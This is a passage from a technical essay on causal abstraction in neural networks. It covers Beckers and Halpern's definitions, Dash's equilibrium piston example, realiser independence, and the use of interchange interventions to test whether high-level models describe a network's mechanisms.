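Beckers and Halpern object that the definition is much too weak. Their most extreme example uses two unrelated models, say of a thermostat and an election. Neither model allows any interventions, and the outside influences on each have only one possible value, so only one state of each model ever occurs. If τ maps every state of the thermostat model to the one state that occurs in the election model, the commuting equation holds. A similar map works in the other direction, so each model is an exact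 transformation of the other.

A high-level model can match a network's distributions under many interventions and still be wrong. Suppose a network has a fair random bit R, and computes B by copying R when A is 0 and flipping it when A is 1. B is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever A is. If the high-level model treats B as a fair random bit that does not depend on A, every intervention on A or B commutes, even though the high-level equation for B omits A, one of its causes.

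To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation, in which the same τ and ω give an exact transformation for every low-level distribution, with a suitable high-level distribution for each. The model of B fails this requirement because B equals A when R is always 0, and a model in which B ignores A cannot reproduce that. They prove that a transformation is uniform exactly when each low-level setting of the outside influences has a high-level counterpart for which both sides of the commuting equation agree. For a network, this means that the high-level equations have to be right for each input, rather than only predict how often each answer occurs.

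Choosing ω freely causes a different problem. In one of their examples, two models have the same variables, X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁, and the only allowed interventions set X₁. In the second, the variables are unconnected, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. If τ changes nothing and ω translates do(X₁ = 1) as do(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1), everything commutes. The models are uniform transformations of each other even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first.

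The same trick can rescue the averaging model with unequal columns. Leave out the noise in Z, and allow only interventions on the whole of W. Then translate do(W = (1, 3)) as do(W̄ = 2, Z̄ = 7.5), and do(W = (4, 0)) as do(W̄ = 2, Z̄ = 6). Every edit commutes, because ω has put the correct answer into the high-level intervention. The equation for Z̄ could be anything, since every intervention replaces it. (Allowing interventions on Z as well would block the trick, by way of order preservation. A researcher could set W to (1, 3) and then set Z to have a mean of 1, which conflicts with a Z̄ already fixed at 7.5.)

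### Deriving ω from τ

Beckers and Halpern's solution is to compute ω from τ instead of choosing it:

1. Take every low-level state in which the edited variables have their new values, letting all the other variables take any values.
2. Apply τ to all of these states.
3. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the edit counts as setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation.

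For the edit W = (1, 3), the states in step 1 include every possible Z. All of them have W̄ = 2, but Z̄ can take any value, so the edit counts only as do(W̄ = 2). The high-level equation then has to predict Z̄, and it should and does fail when the columns are unequal.

This derived ω is the main ingredient of what they call a τ-abstraction. They also require τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state corresponds to some state of the network. Otherwise one could add a switch to the high-level model that is always on in practice, with arbitrary equations for when it is off. No state of the network would correspond to the switch being off, so no experiment could show that those equations were wrong.

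For modularity, the derived ω is the most important of these repairs. Suppose a researcher swaps the activations that make up the name N, and the number of pages P also changes. If the researcher were free to choose ω, they could call the swap an intervention on both N and P and keep the equation for P. With a derived ω, the swap counts as an intervention on N alone, so the change in P is evidence against the model. However, the researcher still chooses τ.

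### Every combination, and separate groups

A τ-abstraction can allow only a few high-level interventions. A strong abstraction must allow every possible high-level intervention, whether on a single variable or any combination of variables, which is the condition of separate setting. Beckers and Halpern think some useful models don't meet this standard, including a model of an object's energy and one that counts black pixels.

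Strong abstraction also requires the low-level list to include every edit that has a translation under the derived ω, which is quite demanding. In another of their examples, the network has three bits, and the high-level variables are Y₁ = (X₁ or X₃) and Y₂ = (X₂ or X₃). After setting X₃ to 0, both high-level variables can still take either value, so the edit counts as no intervention in the high-level model. But if the bits would have been 0, 0 and 1, the edit changes both Y₁ and Y₂ from 1 to 0, whereas making no intervention in the high-level model would leave both at 1. This is therefore not a strong abstraction.

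The averaging model has the same difficulty. If only the first entry of W is set to 4, the other entry can still bring W̄ to any value, so the derived ω maps this intervention to the empty high-level intervention, even though it usually changes W̄. Beckers and Halpern list the averaging model among their strong abstractions, but this is correct only if low-level interventions must set whole groups of variables at once, which their definition of strong abstraction does not require.

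Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition is constructive abstraction, a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable depends only on its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and the high-level model may leave out one more group of low-level variables. A researcher can then set one high-level variable without touching the neurons that make up another. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice.

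Giving each variable its own group does not guarantee that the mechanisms have separate parts. In the earlier example where A and B share the neuron h, A and B can each have their own group, with h in neither. If edits must cover whole groups and leave h unchanged, all the interventions on A and B commute, but the mechanisms for both variables still depend on h.

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, apart from some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. If so, high-level variables that can all be set in every combination must have separate neurons. Wentworth doubts the conjecture in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. He withdrew his first proposed counterexample, a fluid made of particles, and then suggested a second. In the second, the low-level model shuffles some variables into an order given by a separate variable, σ, and the high-level model has the same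 variables unshuffled. The value τ gives each of these high-level variables depends on σ, so their groups of low-level variables overlap. Wentworth was fairly confident that this is a strong abstraction, but he had not ruled out that a different τ would make it constructive. The example resembles virtual memory, and a network that stored a feature in different neurons depending on context would raise the same problem.

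These definitions compare the two models' states but do not directly compare their causal arrows. The review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) notes that one definition, by Otsuka and Saigo, does require arrows to keep their direction. Without such a rule, an abstraction may drop or reverse arrows. Reversals can arise in some physical systems and can lead to false predictions.

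### Systems that settle down

Rubenstein and colleagues also consider systems that change over time until they reach an equilibrium, with τ keeping only the final state. For example, suppose x repeatedly updates to 0.5y + 3 and y to 0.5x. They settle at x = 4 and y = 2. If an intervention holds x at 10 throughout, y settles at 5, which matches the equation y = 0.5x. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the equilibrium model is an exact transformation for all linear systems in which each update brings any two states closer together. The result requires that outside influences stay constant and that each intervention hold its variable fixed for all time.

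However, Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, had already proved that intervening and reaching equilibrium do not always commute. His main example is a gas under a movable piston with a weight on top. At equilibrium, the pressure P balances the weight, and the height of the piston is H = T/P, where T is the temperature. In convenient units, a weight of 5 and a temperature of 50 give P = 5 and H = 10. This suggests a causal model in which the weight determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the height.

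Now suppose someone pins the piston at H = 5. In the equilibrium model, do(H = 5) replaces only the equation for H, so P should still be 5. In the real cylinder, the pins hold the piston in place whatever the weight is, and the pressure becomes T/H = 10.

The equilibrium model fails even more badly under a different intervention. If someone applies a constant upward force greater than the weight to the underside of the piston, the piston accelerates out of the cylinder and there is no equilibrium. The model instead predicts that more force on the underside means more pressure and therefore a lower piston.

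Dash also found that the problem depends on the model's level of detail. A coarser model with only weight, temperature and height gives correct predictions when the piston is pinned, because it has no variable for pressure. Refining a high-level model by adding intermediate steps can therefore introduce errors about interventions.

The two theorems are consistent, which becomes clear from how equations are assigned to variables. The piston moves until the pressure balances the weight, so the balance equation belongs to H, and pinning the piston should remove that equation and leave the gas law in force. But the balance equation does not contain H, so Dash's procedure for deriving an equilibrium model assigns it to the pressure and assigns the gas law to H. Intervening on H in that model therefore removes the gas law, even though it still holds, and keeps the balance equation when the pressure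 no longer balances the weight.

*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) avoids this by keeping each equilibrium equation attached to the variable whose rate of change it came from, and replacing that equation when someone intervenes on the variable. In Rubenstein and colleagues' linear systems, each variable's own equation can always be solved for that variable, so no equation has to be reassigned to another variable. Consistent with this, Dash proves that the two operations commute when a variable directly affects its own rate of change, and that they fail to commute for a class of systems in which it does so only through other variables, as the piston's height does through the pressure.

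The problem does not show up in data from undisturbed systems. Dash simulated a linear version of the piston many times, let it come to rest each time, and gave the results to a standard algorithm for learning causal graphs. With enough data, the algorithm reliably recovered the graph in which pressure determines height, and that graph gives the wrong answer about pinning. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) reaches a related conclusion about water draining from a bathtub, where the graph derived from the equilibrium equations does not specify which experiment corresponds to an intervention on one of its variables.

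Dash concludes that one should be wary of causal reasoning with equilibrium models. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, thinks this is unfair. Pinning the piston and letting it go are different actions that lead to different equilibria, so there was no good reason to expect them to commute. The model of the free piston correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the weight or the temperature. It cannot predict the effect of inserting the pins, just as the model of the pinned piston cannot predict the effect of removing them.

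Weinberger's defence is convincing for a model with a stated list of interventions, and the free piston's list can include weight and temperature but not height. But the defence does not settle whether the height can change while the other mechanisms stay the same. The same caution applies to a high-level equation that researchers infer from a network's ordinary runs. Like the balance of pressure and weight, the equation may hold on all those runs only because of a process that an intervention would stop.

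## When high-level equations stay fixed

Dash's piston shows that an equation can fit every undisturbed run and still fail when someone intervenes. In a deterministic network whose high-level variables have separate groups of low-level variables, the exact condition for ruling this out depends on whether the rest of the network responds differently to realisers that the abstraction map treats as the same.

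### The condition and its proof

Suppose every edit sets whole groups, and some low-level variables may belong to no group. The inputs are variables with their own groups, so running the network on a text means setting the input groups. Once the inputs are set, the network is deterministic.

A high-level variable Y that is not an input satisfies realiser independence if any two settings of the other groups that realise the same high-level values give the same value of Y. To find Y's value for a given setting, we fix every group except Y's at that setting, let the network compute everything else, and use τ to read off Y.

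In the word problem about Mike, a researcher could set the name N to Aquaman by swapping one feature, by copying activations from a text about Aquaman, or by adding an oversized steering vector. If the number of pages P satisfies realiser independence, then P has the same value after all three edits, as long as the other high-level values are the same. That value may differ from 624, because the condition guarantees only that some equation for P exists, and that equation may include N.

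To construct the equation, take any high-level values of the other variables, choose realisers for them, fix the groups at those realisers, and read off Y. By the condition, the choice of realisers makes no difference, so this procedure defines a function f of the high-level values alone. The theorem is that Y = f(the other variables) holds after every intervention on groups other than Y's, however many groups it sets. The proof has four steps:

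1. Perform any such intervention, and let s be the resulting state of the network.
2. Now also fix every remaining group except Y's at the value it already has in s.
3. This changes nothing. The state s satisfies the equations still in force, and it satisfies the new ones because they only set variables to the values they already had. A network without loops has exactly one state that satisfies its equations, so the network is still in s.
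4. Every group except Y's is now fixed, so by the definition of f, the value of Y in s is f applied to the high-level values of those groups. Since s is also the state after the original intervention, the equation held there too.

If there are ten groups besides Y's and the inputs, there are 1,024 choices of which ones to edit, and the same equation covers all of them.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose two settings of the other groups have the same high-level values but lead to different values of Y. An equation for Y takes only the high-level values as input, so it predicts the same value of Y for both settings and must be wrong about at least one. One such pair rules out every possible equation for Y, as long as the list of allowed interventions includes both settings.

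The proof shows that the network's state, once translated, satisfies the high-level equations. But the high-level model predicts the translated state only if it is their only solution. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition of a causal model requires a unique solution under every allowed intervention.

In a network without loops, the high-level equations have only one solution if every variable except the inputs satisfies realiser independence. The proof starts with any high-level state that solves the equations and any choice of realisers for it. Each group whose values have not been set then repeatedly recomputes them from the other groups. Realiser independence keeps the high-level values fixed throughout, while the activations settle, layer by layer, into the state that the network actually computes. The original high-level state must therefore be the translation of the computed state.

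### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state a similar requirement, which they call the abstract invariance condition. Take two low-level states v and v′ with τ(v) = τ(v′). For every group C and every value u of the outside influences,

τ_C(F_C(v, u)) = τ_C(F_C(v′, u))

Here F_C applies the low-level equation of each variable in C once, and τ_C translates the result into a high-level value. Calories illustrate the intended kind of grouping, since five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein both supply 20 calories. A model in which calories affect body mass index can satisfy the condition only if 20 calories have the same effect whichever source they come from.

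They prove that a high-level model exists exactly when the low-level model, or another with the same distributions, satisfies the condition. They also give an algorithm that builds the high-level equations the same way as f above, by choosing any realisers of the arguments, applying the low-level equations and translating the result.

The high-level model inherits all the outside influences of the low-level one. If the input text counted as an outside influence, every high-level equation could take the whole text as a hidden argument and so predict almost anything. When the text counts as a variable instead, it can affect Y only through its high-level values.

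The invariance condition is also stricter than realiser independence when the variables in a group feed one another. Suppose b₁ = a and b₂ = b₁. A is read from a, and B has the group {b₁, b₂} but is read from b₂ alone. Two states can have the same a and b₂ but different values of b₁. Applying the equations once then gives different values of b₂, so the invariance condition fails. Realiser independence still holds, because fixing a makes both b₁ and b₂ equal to a. Rewriting the second equation as b₂ = a satisfies the invariance condition and changes nothing else as long as every edit sets b₁ and b₂ together.

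Xia and Bareinboim also prove that a high-level model that matches the observations will almost never match the results of interventions unless assumptions constrain it. In one of their examples, a cancer drug comes in two doses, and the high-level model has one variable for whether a patient took both. Taking both doses helps only rich patients, who are also more likely to take both. Among people who choose to take both, 85 per cent recover. A high-level model can match every observed frequency and still predict that 85 per cent would recover if everyone had to take both doses, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

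### Total cholesterol

Medical researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. To test this, they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, some experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The diets could raise the total through the harmful low-density kind (LDL) or the protective high-density kind (HDL).

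Suppose that risk = LDL − HDL. Here are two ways to perform do(total = 10):

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | −6 |

In Xia and Bareinboim's version of the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL are each either 0 or 1. A total of 1 means a 90 per cent chance of heart disease if it comes from LDL and a 10 per cent chance if it comes from HDL, so no equation for risk in terms of total cholesterol can give both answers.

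The same thing can happen in a network. Let a feature F be the sum of two neurons, h₁ + h₂, and let a later neuron read their difference, h₁ − h₂. Suppose also that h₁ is four times h₂ on every ordinary input. A researcher starts with h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 1, and raises F from 5 to 10:

| Edit | h₁ | h₂ | F | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Raise both equally | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 3 |
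| Raise h₁ only | 9 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Raise h₂ only | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Keep h₁ = 4h₂ | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Steering along the direction of F would raise both neurons equally, and this edit suggests that F has no effect on the later neuron. Raising h₁ alone suggests that the effect is positive, and raising h₂ alone suggests a negative one. As with the diets, each result is correct for its own edit, but none of them is the effect of F.

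Ordinary inputs give no warning of this, because on them the difference is always exactly 0.6F.

### Repairing a model that fails

One remedy is to choose different variables. Xia and Bareinboim replace total cholesterol with the difference LDL − HDL. In their model, this difference is 0 for people with neither kind of cholesterol and for people with both kinds. The two groups have the same chance of heart disease, so the condition holds.

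Replacing F with h₁ − h₂ works in the same way for the neuron that reads the difference. But if another neuron reads h₁ + h₂, the high-level model needs both the sum and the difference, which together contain exactly as much information as h₁ and h₂. The new model is then correct but no simpler. Splitting variables always produces a correct model eventually, because in the worst case that model is the network itself.

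The sum and the difference also depend on the same two neurons, so they do not have separate groups of neurons. To separate them, a researcher would first have to recode the neurons' values into new coordinates. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a formal account of abstractions that begin with such a recoding.

Merging high-level variables can help when the groups of low-level variables they depend on overlap. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, the high-level model has one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half of an image and another for the number in the left half. Because the halves overlap, no edit to the pixels qualifies as setting only the upper count. Replacing both variables with a single count for the area the two halves cover gives a strong abstraction. Merging cannot fix the problem with total cholesterol, because that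 variable already discards too much information.

Another remedy, as with the sum S earlier, is to restrict the interventions. If every edit has to keep h₁ = 4h₂, the later neuron always reads 0.6F. Beckers and Halpern use a restriction to rescue their model of three bits, in which Y₁ = (X₁ or X₃) and Y₂ = (X₂ or X₃). If every allowed edit includes X₃ = 0, then Y₁ equals X₁ and Y₂ equals X₂. But this restriction rules out leaving the network unedited, so the model does not cover ordinary runs.

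Some restrictions on interventions reflect what people can physically do. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, where someone can remove the bulbs but cannot reach the switch. The list of interventions therefore includes turning either bulb off but not turning one on. In a network, a researcher can set any activation to any value, so a restriction needs another justification. For example, the list might include only interventions that set activations to values the network produces on some input.

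A restriction on edits can also remove the guarantee of a unique solution. Suppose a network copies its input x three times in a row, so that a₁ = x, b = a₁ and a₂ = b. Let A represent the group {a₁, a₂} and take its value from a₂, let B represent b, and require every edit to A to set a₁ and a₂ to the same value. If B is fixed, A equals B, and if A is fixed, B equals A. Both equations hold after every allowed edit, but together they have infinitely many solutions. When x is 1, the network sets A and B to 1, but the equations also allow both to be 0. Xia and Bareinboim rule out such cases by requiring that no causal path leave a group and later return to it, as the path from a₁ through b to a₂ does here.

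### Averaging over realisers

A high-level intervention could also stand for an average over its realisers. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) develop this idea in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. They point out that reducing the dimension of data always discards information, and that the invariance condition fails whenever a later function uses the discarded information. To solve this, they weight each realiser by its natural probability, given the variable's direct causes.

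Their example has two insurance companies and three plans:

| Plan | Price | Offered by company 1 | Offered by company 2 | Claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | Cheap | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | Expensive | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The high-level model records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. When company 1 offers a cheap plan, it is plan 1 four times out of five. So at company 1, do(cheap) gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2 the proportions are reversed, and the rate is 0.26. (For both companies together, the paper gives 0.596, which weights them 0.7 and 0.3. But its own model makes the companies equally likely, so the answer should be 0.5.)

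Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model built this way correctly answers every high-level question about interventions, provided that each intervention has this averaged meaning. But the model needs additional causal arrows. The company affects claims only through the plan in the low-level model, but the high-level equation for claims must also include the company, because the company affects which cheap plan a customer is likely to have.

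Two effects of the same high-level variable can also be correlated in a way that the variable does not explain. If two neurons both depend on h₁ − h₂, they rise and fall together even while F stays at 10.

Averaging also makes the high-level equation less modular. Suppose company 1 started offering the two cheap plans equally often. Its approval rate under do(cheap) would fall from 0.74 to 0.5, even though it still decided claims in the same way. The averaged equation holds under interventions that set the company or the type of plan, but not when companies change how they choose plans. Similarly, researchers who measured the average effect of a feature on one collection of texts could not assume that the same equation would hold on another collection where different realisers are common.

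### Mechanism-level abstraction

Realiser independence guarantees that an equation for Y exists, but not that a separate part of the network implements it. In section 6.2 of their paper, Lorenz and Tull define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level equation corresponds to a particular piece of the network. The piece for Y takes only the groups of Y's direct causes as inputs and outputs Y's group. Running the piece and then translating its output must give the same value as translating the inputs and then applying the high-level equation. The pieces must also fit together into the network's own wiring under every high-level intervention.

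Their Theorem 51 shows when a constructive abstraction meets this standard. Each high-level variable Y has a collection, which consists of Y's own group of low-level variables and any other low-level variables with a path to that group that avoids the groups of Y's direct causes. Lorenz and Tull call the grouping "simple" if no variable's collection contains a member of another variable's group, and "extra-simple" if no two collections overlap. For deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction extends to the mechanism level exactly when its grouping is simple. Models with random mechanisms ordinarily need an extra-simple grouping.

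An abstraction fails this test if, for example, B's group contains two neurons, b and b′, but τ uses only b to determine B's value. Let b depend only on the input, and let b′ copy a neuron a that belongs to another variable, A. If nothing later uses b′, every intervention commutes, and the equation for B correctly leaves out A. But a has a direct path into B's group, so no piece of the network computes both b and b′ without taking a as an input, and the grouping is not simple. In this case, the researcher can easily fix the problem by dropping b′ from B's group.

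The neuron h that A and B shared in an earlier example shows why randomness matters. It has paths to both of their groups but belongs to neither, so the grouping is simple but not extra-simple. In a deterministic network, we can describe A and B as if each had its own copy of h, because the copies would always have the same value, but if h were random, they might differ.

Even mechanism-level abstraction therefore does not guarantee the condition of separate parts for neural networks, because changing h still changes the rules for both A and B. An extra-simple grouping does guarantee it, because each low-level variable then contributes to at most one high-level equation, unless it belongs to the group of a shared cause.

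Theorem 51 implies that this class of abstractions can be defined entirely in terms of mechanisms and input-output behaviour, without mentioning interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest has a simple grouping.

Transformers are a hard case because the residual stream carries information from the input past every layer. Unless the groups of Y's direct causes block all of these paths, the equation for Y has to list the inputs as causes, even if they make no difference to Y once its other causes are fixed. This is because the test depends only on which paths exist.

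### Interventions that change rules

The proof at the start of this section also covers soft interventions, which replace rules instead of fixing values, because it does not require the edits to be constants. After any change to the rules of other groups, one can still fix those groups at their new values, and Y's equation holds as before. The change must not create loops or alter the rules of Y's group or of any ungrouped variables that feed into it, so it cannot change h.

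Soft interventions are harder to translate into the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a network that multiplies two integers, with a high-level model that records only whether each number is even. A product is even exactly when at least one of its factors is, so the high-level equation is an "or". Changing the rule for the second number so that it is twice its original value is a soft intervention on the network. It makes that number always even, so in the high-level model it is a hard intervention that sets "the second number is even" to true.

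Other soft interventions have more than one possible translation. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are never both odd, and that someone changes the rule for a third variable to X₁ + X₂. Here are two candidates for the high-level rule that says whether X₃ is even:

| X₁ | X₂ | X₁ + X₂ | "Both are even or both are odd" | "Both are even" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | True | True |
| Even | Odd | Odd | False | False |
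| Odd | Even | Odd | False | False |
| Odd | Odd | Even | True | False |

The candidates differ only in the last row, which never occurs. Massidda and colleagues prove that the intervention map is ambiguous in all such cases. This matters when changing variables one at a time, because a researcher might next set X₁ and X₂ to odd numbers, and the two translations would then lead to different predictions.

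One solution is to require each pair of equations to agree on every combination of values, including combinations the network never produces. This leaves only the first candidate, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Like the abstract invariance condition, the requirement applies the equations once to arbitrary states. The intervention map is then unique and has an explicit formula, which consists of choosing any realisers of the high-level arguments, applying the edited low-level equations, and translating the result.

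The formula can also translate some edits to part of a group. In another of their examples, a network adds two bits, Y₁ and Y₂, and stores the answer as a carry bit and a last bit. The high-level variable Y₃ is the sum, which is twice the carry bit plus the last bit. Fixing the last bit at 1 does not fix the sum, because the carry bit still depends on the inputs. It changes the rule for the sum to

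Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1

so that 0 + 0 gives 1 and 1 + 1 gives 3. A hard intervention on half of a group has become a soft intervention on the high-level variable.

Zeroing one of the neurons that make up a feature could likewise count as a new rule for the feature, but only if the other neurons' contribution depends solely on the feature's high-level causes. If that contribution also depends on details that τ discards, the edit still can't be translated into the high-level model.

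### Low-rank connections

Some networks satisfy realiser independence because of how they are connected. Suppose the only neurons that read h₁ and h₂ are r₁ = 2(h₁ + h₂) and r₂ = 3(h₁ + h₂) + 1. Then (8, 2) and (2, 8) have the same effect on the rest of the network, so F = h₁ + h₂ is a safe high-level variable. The weights from h₁ and h₂ form the matrix [[2, 2], [3, 3]], which has rank 1, so r₁ and r₂ depend on h₁ and h₂ only through a single number. If r₂ read h₁ − h₂ instead, the matrix would have rank 2 and F would not determine both neurons' values.

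In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) generalise this idea to systems in which low-level variables affect one another only through a smaller number of factors. Each factor is a function of some low-level variables, and other low-level variables are functions of the factors. They prove that a model containing only the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model. Unlike in a constructive abstraction, the groups of low-level variables that determine each factor may overlap, so one neuron can contribute to several factors.

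Rank here depends on which variables are connected, not on the connection weights. So a fully connected layer has rank 1, because a single factor connected to all the neurons reproduces the pattern of connections. But if the layer's weight matrix has full rank, that factor would in practice have to carry as many numbers as the layer has neurons. The theorem would still hold, but the high-level variable would be the whole layer. A useful abstraction therefore needs few factors, each carrying little information.

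In this framework, setting one neuron to a constant changes the rule of every factor that the neuron feeds. Suppose the factor Z₃ depends on two neurons, X₄ and X₆, which depend on the factors Z₁ and Z₂ respectively. Setting X₄ to a constant changes Z₃'s rule by replacing the influence of Z₁ with that constant. If X₄ also fed another factor, that factor's rule would change too, so the theorem does not guarantee that researchers can change factors one at a time.

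It would help here to assume, as Saulus and colleagues do, that each factor has at least one "anchor" neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that depends only on that factor. They use this assumption to prove that the pattern of connections determines the factors uniquely, apart from their labels. But setting the first kind of anchor also changes one factor's rule without changing the others. This is similar to Cartwright's requirement that each effect have its own cause, although the assumption doesn't guarantee that the anchor can move its factor to every value.

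The anchors do not determine the scale on which a factor is measured, because any one-to-one recoding of the factor's values leaves the low-level behaviour unchanged. Further assumptions, such as linear equations, can restrict which recodings are allowed.

Saulus and colleagues also trained a model to find the factors in simulated data. Where theory predicted that it could recover them up to a linear rescaling, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83, with 1 being perfect. In the settings where they also tested random mixing, the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93, while randomly mixing either the learned or the true factors gave scores between 0.58 and 0.70. The method therefore recovers much of the structure, but its margin over random mixing is smaller than the 0.83 average alone suggests. The simulated systems also had factors and anchors built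 in, which trained language models may lack.

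## Testing high-level modularity with interchange interventions

Researchers test a high-level model on a sample of edits, because a trained language model has too many possible activation settings to check realiser independence across all of them. The usual edit is an interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the value it takes on a different input.

### A swap between two runs

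A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, holds the third separately, and then combines them:

S = x + y

Z = z

Y = S + Z

Suppose the network has two hidden neurons, and we think the first one holds S. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 3, 5). It outputs 9.
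2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). It outputs 15. Record the value of the first neuron.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the first neuron with the recorded value and let the network compute the rest.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. On the source input S is 4 + 5 = 9, so the swap is do(S = 9), and the model predicts 9 + 5 = 14.
5. Compare the two. If the network also outputs 14, the swap agrees with the hypothesis.

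An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses a value, not only whether the value is present. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu, et al., 2021) describes an adding network with three hidden neurons, which hold x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output depends only on the second neuron. The first neuron holds x + y exactly, but replacing its value with one from another input does not change the output.

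### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose outcome the high-level model predicts correctly. For example, take a network whose two hidden neurons hold x + z and y. It adds perfectly, but the hypothesis that its first neuron holds x + y is wrong. Here are four swaps of that neuron into the base input (1, 3, 5):

| Source | Model predicts | Network outputs | Agree? |
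|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 13 | No |
| (2, 4, 6) | 11 | 11 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 5 | 3 | No |
| (7, 1, 1) | 13 | 11 | No |

The accuracy on these four is 25 per cent. A swap agrees only when y − z is the same in both inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, the accuracy over all million pairs of inputs is 6.7 per cent. If each number is 0 or 1, the accuracy over all pairs is 37.5 per cent.

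The hypothesis is equally wrong in both cases, so a score means little unless we also know what a wrong hypothesis would score on the same inputs. We would not have found the mistake by measuring ordinary accuracy, because the network always gives the right sum.

### Why the values come from real inputs

To perform do(S = 9) directly, a researcher would have to know how the network encodes sums in order to find a realiser of 9. Copying the neuron's value from a run on (4, 5, 6) avoids this, because if the hypothesis is right, that value is a realiser of 9, even if it is −0.37. Copying also rules out edits like the oversized steering vectors in Shih and colleagues' experiments, since the edited part is at least in a state that some input produces.

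However, swaps test only the realisers that occur on ordinary inputs. In the earlier example, the feature is F = h₁ + h₂, h₁ is four times h₂ on every ordinary input, and a later neuron takes h₁ − h₂ as input. Every copied realiser of F = 10 is therefore the pair (8, 2), so the equation "difference = 0.6F" scores 100 per cent even though it fails for other realisers.

A perfect score thus supports Woodward's weaker requirement, that the effect be uniform across the realisers likely to occur. We can't infer from it what steering or zeroing would do, or what would happen on texts where other realisers are common.

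### Single tests and joint tests

Geiger and colleagues (2021) argue that the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the adding network if swaps of S agree for every pair of inputs and swaps of Z do too. This is right if the output is computed from those two neurons alone, because setting S from one source and Z from another is then the same as running the network on the second source and swapping in S from the first.

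It stops being right when the output also reads something that the swaps leave alone. Suppose the network keeps backup copies of both values, S* and Z*, and computes

Y = S + Z + (S − S*)(Z − Z*)

On ordinary runs the backups equal the originals, so the last term is zero. If we swap only S or only Z, one of the brackets is still zero, so the output matches the high-level model in every single-variable test. But swapping both from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5) gives 9 + 6 + 5 × 1 = 20, while the high-level model predicts 15.

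That network is contrived, but simple redundancy causes the same problem. Let A and B both copy a positive input x, and let Y = max(A, B). Consider a high-level model in which Y equals x regardless of A and B. Zeroing either variable alone leaves Y at x, because the other still holds x, so the model passes both tests. But if we zero both variables, Y drops to 0 while the model still predicts x.

In this network, a swap can reveal an effect that zeroing does not. Copying A from a run with x = 8 into a run with x = 3 raises Y to 8, but zeroing A leaves Y unchanged, so the swap does not show that Y needs A. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring necessity from patching. Patching a component shows that the edit is enough to change the behaviour, but other pathways may be able to produce the behaviour without that component.

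Single swaps can also fail to detect any effect. Suppose A, B and C each copy the same input bit, and Y is the majority of the three. Swapping one variable never changes Y, so a model in which none of them matters passes every single-variable test. With five copies, swapping two variables never changes Y either, so tests on all fifteen sets of one or two variables would support the wrong model. Swapping any three to the opposite bit changes Y and refutes that model. With more copies, more variables must be swapped together, so no fixed number is enough for every network.

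We can test the equation for Y by setting every group except Y's at once, taking each group's value from a different source, and reading off Y. For the reason given in the proof about realiser independence, these tests also cover edits to fewer groups, as long as they include the values that the unedited groups would have had. So a model with ten variables needs ten kinds of test instead of one for each of its 1,024 subsets.

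However, researchers can only sample the tests of each kind, because nine groups with a thousand possible sources each give 10²⁷ combinations. When Y is an intermediate variable, they also have to read the value of Y itself, whereas interchange intervention accuracy usually compares only the final outputs.

### Worst-case and average error

Few hypotheses about real networks score 100 per cent, so we need to measure how wrong a high-level model is. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines this error using a distance between high-level states, and researchers choose the distance according to what they care about. The error is the largest distance, across all allowed edits and inputs, between the network's translated state and the state the high-level model predicts. An error of zero means that the abstraction is exact.

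The worst case can be too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the average temperature is 70°F. Beckers and colleagues therefore define another error that averages over inputs and realisers, weighting each realiser by how likely people are to use it, but still takes the worst case over high-level interventions.

The two kinds of error can differ greatly. Here are four realisers of F = 10, with made-up probabilities. The high-level equation predicts that the later neuron's value will be 6.

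| (h₁, h₂) | Later neuron | Error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 6 | 0 | 97% |
| (9, 1) | 8 | 2 | 1% |
| (6.5, 3.5) | 3 | 3 | 1% |
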